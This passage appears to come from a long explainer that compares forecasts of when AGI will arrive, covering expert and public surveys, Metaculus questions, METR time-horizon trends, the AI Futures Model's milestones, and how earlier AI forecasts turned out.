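The medians are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation, so the second milestone should not come later than the first. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that some researchers may have expected people to keep certain jobs, such as priest, however capable machines became. Others may not have thought hard about the question. Respondents may also have pictured a task as something a model does in one go and an occupation as years of work with colleagues and responsibilities.

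The researchers' answers about their own profession are also inconsistent with their answers about all tasks. They gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. But they gave it a 25% chance of being able to do every task by the early 2030s, and those tasks would have to include an AI researcher's.

These answers differ from each other much more than opinion has changed over time. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists medians of 2061 from a 2017 survey, 2068 from a 2018 survey and 2060 from a 2019 survey. The AI Impacts median for "every task" moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after the release of ChatGPT. The gap between the "task" and "occupation" answers is more than five times as large as that shift.

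These figures are now mainly of historical interest. 80,000 Hours still had to use the 2023 round in a review with other figures as recent as February 2026, and thought that researchers would probably give earlier dates if asked again. A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence covered methods instead of dates, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold that view and still expect AGI soon from a new approach.

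Other surveys define AGI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined it as systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a standard few employers would require a colleague to meet.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. It has two long-running questions about AGI, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. In mid-2026, the median forecast for the arrival of the first "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, with a 25% chance by September 2026 and a 75% chance by November 2029. To qualify, according to The Decoder, a single system must pass several tests, including solving the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system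 must also be able to explain how it works.

The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also meet other conditions, including general robotic abilities. In mid-2026 the median forecast was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036.

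This Metaculus forecast has changed a lot. In 2020 the median date was about 50 years away. An early 2025 copy of the page shows April 2030. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033, but within months it moved more than two years earlier.

80,000 Hours considers the criteria both too strict and too lenient. A system that could do any remote job would still fail if it couldn't control a robot. But no condition tests whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. An AI colleague could therefore arrive before or after the Metaculus date, even if the forecasters are right about the question they were asked.

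### People who work on AI safety and national security

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on risks to human survival, asked attendees when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median year was 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI and 2030 for a 25% chance. About 73% put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% or more.

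The summit respondents' median date is 17 years earlier than that of the institute's experts, although the summit's definition includes manual work. Several respondents said including manual work made their dates later, and one put the delay at one to three years. The institute's definition is stricter in other ways, as it covers every office occupation and requires a majority vote. The two groups also differ, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 is less likely to make a career of AI safety or be invited to the summit.

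The middle half of the attendees' median dates fall between 2031 and 2036. This range shows how closely they agree on the median, but it doesn't measure how confident each of them is. One person's forecast may be far wider. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting rapid progress, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

Most respondents in a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers also expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years, according to a member of the survey team interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) presents the results. The institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns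 on the dangers of advanced AI, so people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the public the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). When the polling firm Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure was 44%, a five-point difference that chance alone would rarely produce in samples this large.

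Asking people about their own work is more useful to employers than asking about all occupations, because people know their own jobs well. On average, Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their current work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected it to be able to do at least 80%. Even so, 95% of the staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year.

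Anthropic staff and the public hardly disagree about present systems. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thinks AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expect it to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19 to 40% of the public say AI will never do it, compared with at most 2% of staff. Seeing Anthropic's models up close does not seem to have given staff a much higher opinion of what AI can do today, so most of the disagreement is about how fast it will improve.

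Familiarity with AI explains some of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it. But the figure for Anthropic's staff is 96%. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expect that it could do 40% of their own work, compared with 75% for the staff. Anthropic attracts people who expect AI to become very powerful, and it sells the product they are forecasting. Staff may also know about research that outsiders don't, but the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from inside knowledge and how much from enthusiasm.

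### The dates side by side

The table lists the main results, with milestones ordered by their earliest median. Anthropic's survey gives no median year, but its percentages show whether the median answer falls before or after the end of 2030.

| Milestone | Group | Date asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus forecasters | Mid-2026 | September 2027 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2028 |
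| Same | Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| Same | US public | April–May 2026 | 2037 |
| Nobel-level discovery | Anthropic staff | August 2026 | 2030 or earlier |
| Same | US public | August 2026 | After 2030 |
| General AI, including robotics | Metaculus forecasters | Mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| AI can automate over 90% of roles | 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | 2033 |
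| Panel majority agrees AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Same | Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Machines do every task better | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

Few of these rows can be compared directly, because most differ in both the milestone and who was asked. Two older forecasts come closer to isolating the effect of who was asked. In 2022, superforecasters in a tournament on existential risks gave a 1% chance of general AI by 2030, using much the same criteria as the harder Metaculus question. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% for the same year. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety had itself given later dates in 2022. New evidence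 therefore explains part of the difference, and the choice of forecasters probably explains the rest.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute asked its panel what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert answered 23%, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced the panel, originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

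An expected share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who expected a 23% share would think rapid progress about 4% likely.

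Nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. The text ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore mixes votes with probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute corrected the report's wording but defended the question. It wants to score its panellists' accuracy, and anyone can count the panel's votes even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own view from what that person expects others to say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, but replied that one question can't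 measure both what people believe about AI and how much they trust the panel. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that the institute can score.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids half of this problem. It asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will vote that AGI has come, so an expert who is sure that AGI will come could still answer 80% because the panel might not agree.

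Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, which Bouchard considered very unlikely. If the slowest option is already ambitious, respondents may take it as a hint about what is normal and raise their other forecasts. The institute replied that people were choosing the closest match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that its panellists could understand this. Even if the question is logical, the hint could still affect people who understand it. Giving some panellists a less ambitious set of scenarios would show the size of the effect.

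Summaries can also introduce errors. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog post on its fifth wave left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions and that wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters, but readers can check the complaint against the report.

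### Who the experts are, and what they know

In its first three waves, the institute found little evidence for the common suspicion that each profession sees AI through its own interests, with economists sceptical and industry staff enthusiastic. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small enough to hide modest differences. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement, 2026) summarises a separate survey led by Karger, in which AI experts and the public were somewhat more inclined than superforecasters to expect rapid progress, but there were large disagreements within each group. An interest in AI, or a career built on expecting it to matter, seems to influence people's forecasts more than their profession does.

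No group is an obvious authority on how close AGI is. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers can publish papers on one kind of algorithm without being good at forecasting the whole field, and that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting a new technology. Superforecasters and the public have underestimated recent progress the most, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

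Surveys are still good evidence of opinion. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a very demanding form of AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), so arrival in the 2030s is not a fringe idea. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to 30% of experts saying that an aeroplane will explode, when passengers would not wait for a consensus before acting. That is a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence for any particular date.

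The members of a large panel mostly read the same public evidence, so their forecasts are not hundreds of independent measurements of AI. One panellist explained a forecast of moderate progress by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to 2030, when AI would be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months. If the trend breaks, that forecast fails, and so do those of any other panellists who relied on the same chart.

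## Forecasts from trends and mathematical models

The simplest forecast extends a trend until it reaches a target. For METR's time horizons, that takes a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target length:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

The best model METR had tested by May 2026 had a time horizon of about 16 hours. A working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is seven doublings away. The doubling time was seven months in METR's first results and 3.6 months on checkable tasks in its November update.

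The table repeats the calculation starting from 16 minutes, Naam's estimate of the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time in October 2026.

| Start | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.6 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | May 2028 | June 2030 |
| 16 minutes, October 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2029 | August 2030 |
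| 16 minutes, October 2026 | 7 months | March 2032 | April 2034 |

Starting from 16 minutes instead of 16 hours adds 5.9 doublings, which take 21 months at the fast rate and 41 months at the slow one, so the starting measure matters about as much as the doubling time. The fast rate may also be too fast for the lower start, because OpenAI's records suggest that its 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold between March and October. At that pace, the horizon would double roughly every year and a half and would not reach a working month until about 2041.

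Naam's starting point is at the pessimistic end. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Correcting for that difference delays the dates in the first row by four to six months. Redwood Research also estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would already have a horizon of more than a working month on those.

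In 2025, METR's trend suggested that AI systems would be able to complete month-long tasks by early 2030, with a success rate of about 50%, as 張 (2025) reported in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*. The same seven-month doubling time now gives May 2028, because the length of tasks AI systems can complete has since grown faster than the trend.

None of these dates is a date for AGI. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized the widespread view that METR's study confirmed AGI would arrive within five years. An agent with a one-year horizon would still fail half of its year-long tasks, and those tasks would be clean ones.

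### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A trend in time horizons depends on one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI can then compare an old model with a new one that never took the same tests, as long as other models link the two. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything.

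The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the leading model at 161 on the index in August 2026 and the best models' gains at 15 points a year. Naam's rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, so 15 points a year means one doubling every four months. That is close to METR's recent rates, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both measures rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

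A trend can also steepen for a temporary reason. Anthropic's models have gained points almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview might be a larger kind of model, in which case the jump would not repeat. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration counts against that explanation. The article's other suggestion, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, is harder to dismiss.

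Nobody knows what score on the index an AI colleague would have, so a slope can show that models are improving faster, but not how far they are from being colleagues.

### How the AI Futures Model works

A mathematical model can include the possibility that AI may speed up its own development, which a straight-line trend leaves out. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, an early attempt at such forecasting, estimated the computing power AI would need from comparisons with the human brain. Forecasters now have data on what AI systems do, and the report is mainly of historical interest.

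The AI Futures Project published its own model in December 2025. Its milestones are:

- Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding
- Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work
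- artificial superintelligence, which goes well beyond them.

The listed milestones do not include an AI colleague. TED-AI would be far more capable than an ordinary remote job requires, while an Automated Coder might be of little use to an accountant.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a way to train an equally good AI system with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold on the same machines.

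Engineers and AI agents write the code for experiments, which run on the company's computers. How much the company learns also depends on research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run. The results make the software more efficient, so the next model is more capable. That model can do more of the coding and eventually choose better experiments, which speeds up the next round. In August the group added a delay to its forecasting model, because a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better methods. The delay made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely in the forecast.

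Suppose a milestone needs 24 months of progress at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and its contribution (the extra 0.7) stays the same, the milestone takes 14 months. If feedback doubles that contribution every six months, the milestone takes about ten months.

The parameters for research taste have a large effect on what happens after coding is automated. One is how quickly AI's taste improves as models become more capable. Another is how much more a top researcher gets out of the same experiments than a median one, estimated at about four times. The evidence cited includes preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But METR's researchers rated none of the models' proposals for new evaluations useful, so taste on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to taste in general.

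### Which assumptions move the date

The group first used METR's time horizons to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, but it is unclear what horizon one would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, based on revenue and on coding uplift.

Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1:

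waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
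| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |

The forecast depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well, and hardly at all on the required uplift. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 for present uplift come from METR's follow-up trial with programmers, which METR believes was biased downwards. The figure of 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff.

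The doubling time has a similar problem. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, or doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

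The revenue method extends the relationship between the leading AI company's annual revenue and the ECI. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, but the forecasters expect growth to slow soon, so their median estimates of the current rate are only five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue is informative because people pay for AI only if they find it useful, but it also grows when a company devotes more of its computers to customers. Its growth rate has also changed a lot. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The rate rose partly because Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, made up more of the total.

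All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting some of the parameters.

### How the authors' dates have changed

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. This is normal when a forecast has a long tail, because the probability spread over distant years makes the median later than the most likely year. Many journalists missed the distinction, and the group published a correction in January 2026. Longterm Wiki summarises the correction in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines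 Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

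The dates had moved later during 2025. Lifland's median for AGI, for example, went from 2033 in July to 2035 in November. The reversal in April had several causes, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's new task set showed faster growth, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

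Lifland's doubling time was 4.5 months, half a month longer than Kokotajlo's, and the AI Futures Project lists this among the main differences between them. Over ten doublings, that difference adds only five months, so it accounts for little of the two-year gap between their April medians. Lifland also adds time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

Other forecasters revised their dates in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that, among the forecasters it tracked, most who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, and all who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They were reacting to the same new models, so their agreement adds little evidence. FutureSearch also notes that forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now.

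### The November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI supplied 80% of the increase, which implies that Anthropic moves about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). That is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

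All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. But KSL reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow it.

They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
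|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

February 2027 is the least reliable date. Fewer than 4% of the model's runs had produced such a large speed-up, so the date comes from unusual combinations of parameters. A result the model considered this unlikely also suggests that the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues accept this and list possible explanations, but they have not settled on one. The date moved later when they kept only the runs that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

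The other methods don't depend on those runs, but they rely heavily on one company's data. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration was only 1.3-fold. With the same 80% share, AI would then multiply the pace by about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz, so the result would be much less surprising. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas TED-AI would have to handle messy ones.

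In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems a more reasonable response to a single study with such a wide range. Lifland's median for this milestone moved by about three years in three months, which suggests that the next large study could move it by years again.

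### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a model of how long it will take to automate AI research almost fully. Kwa's median forecast for automating more than 99% of this work was late 2032, close to Lifland's forecast at the time for the Automated Coder. The simpler model has far fewer parameters and tracks the overall share of the work that is automated, instead of treating coding and research taste as separate stages.

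In this kind of model, an error of a few percentage points in the automated share of work makes little difference when the share is around 50%, but a large one when it is near 100%. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. At 99%, they produce 100 times as much.

A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but its data are no better. Kwa's forecast of 2032 also came nine months before METR's report on Anthropic, so it differs from the November forecasts because of new evidence as well as a different method.

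### Limits on growth

Extra researchers don't help much if they have to wait for computers. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort times the square root of computing power for experiments. Then making progress 1.7 times as fast with the same computing power takes 2.9 times the research effort (1.7²). This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration in progress much more impressive than staff becoming 1.7 times as productive.

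Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets AI do research twice as fast but requires 1.5 times as much research as the previous doubling. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating without extra people or computers. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, it takes 50% longer and progress slows down. In a note listed by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether this feedback could sustain itself.

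At Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and this analysis is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

Money is likely to limit the growth of training compute later. A company that spends $1 billion on training and triples the amount every year would spend $81 billion after four years and $729 billion after six. Many forecasters therefore expect compute to grow more slowly from around 2030. That slowdown would hardly affect a milestone expected in 2028, but it could delay a more distant one by many years.

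The AI Futures Project attributes the long tail in its forecasts partly to slower growth in computing power and research staff. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. If AI has not automated coding by the time spending levels off, further progress will depend mainly on better ideas and cheaper chips, which could take decades.

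## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked because their deadlines have passed since 2022. Forecasts of test scores and revenue have mostly been too low, while well-known predictions that AI would soon do whole jobs have mostly set dates that were too early. This difference partly reflects who made the forecasts and which ones could be scored.

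### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of those questions had come due. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests.

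| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Luck could explain one result that had been given a 9% chance, but it is unlikely to explain four. If the four results were independent, the chance of seeing them all would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts', which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the results were not independent, because a better language model does better on every test. If the four questions were effectively one question, the ratio would be only 2.5 to 1 (24.6 ÷ 9.7). The right ratio is between the two,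 probably nearer the low end.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Perhaps experts expect more progress in their own fields, which helps their scores when a field speeds up. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

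### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast AI progress over the coming year. Most respondents had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI later reviewed their answers. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open.

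| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
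| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI counted Cybench as the only clear miss among the benchmarks, but it was using a score of 66.3% for OSWorld at the time. The corrected score shows that the OSWorld forecast was a moderate underestimate too. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might bring closer scrutiny.

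The revenue forecast was the least accurate of the financial and technical forecasts, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Tripling from the correct starting figure would have given about $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

One forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel was far too low. The median expert expected the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

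### Todd's comparison of groups

In October 2026, Todd compared his own and several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

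Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He notes that formal validation could take several years.

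He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When scores are far from a benchmark's ceiling, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a score double should expect it to double again rather than gain another two points.

Todd's timing slightly biases the count toward underestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low can be shown wrong by October, while one that was too high can't be shown wrong until the year is over. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may still prove too high. The FrontierMath and mathematics errors are far too large for this bias to matter.

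### How *AI 2027* has done

The scenario in *AI 2027* was somewhat faster than even its authors expected. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario. Progress that took 12 months instead of the scenario's nine has a pace of 75%. At that pace, an event 24 months into the scenario would happen after 32 months.

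Their overall figure was 65% in February, and a preliminary update in July raised it to 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. Weighting every prediction equally would have raised February's mean to 75% and its median to 84%.

Coding scores were behind the scenario, which predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. Revenue was ahead, and the lead grew. According to Todd, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would make $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion. Time horizons grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, and the two figures differ because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. AI's contribution to research was also behind, until METR's study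 of Anthropic put it five months ahead.

A scenario that many readers took for science fiction has been a better guide to 2025 and 2026 than the median superforecaster. It was also right that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. However, its authors graded their own predictions and chose which quantities to predict.

### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, and five had come due by August. The one success was AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were:

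- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

Jessica Taylor's collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet that a company called HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. It also includes a prediction by a commentator on X that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. In October 2025, Manus led the Remote Labor Index by completing 2.5% of the index's freelance projects.

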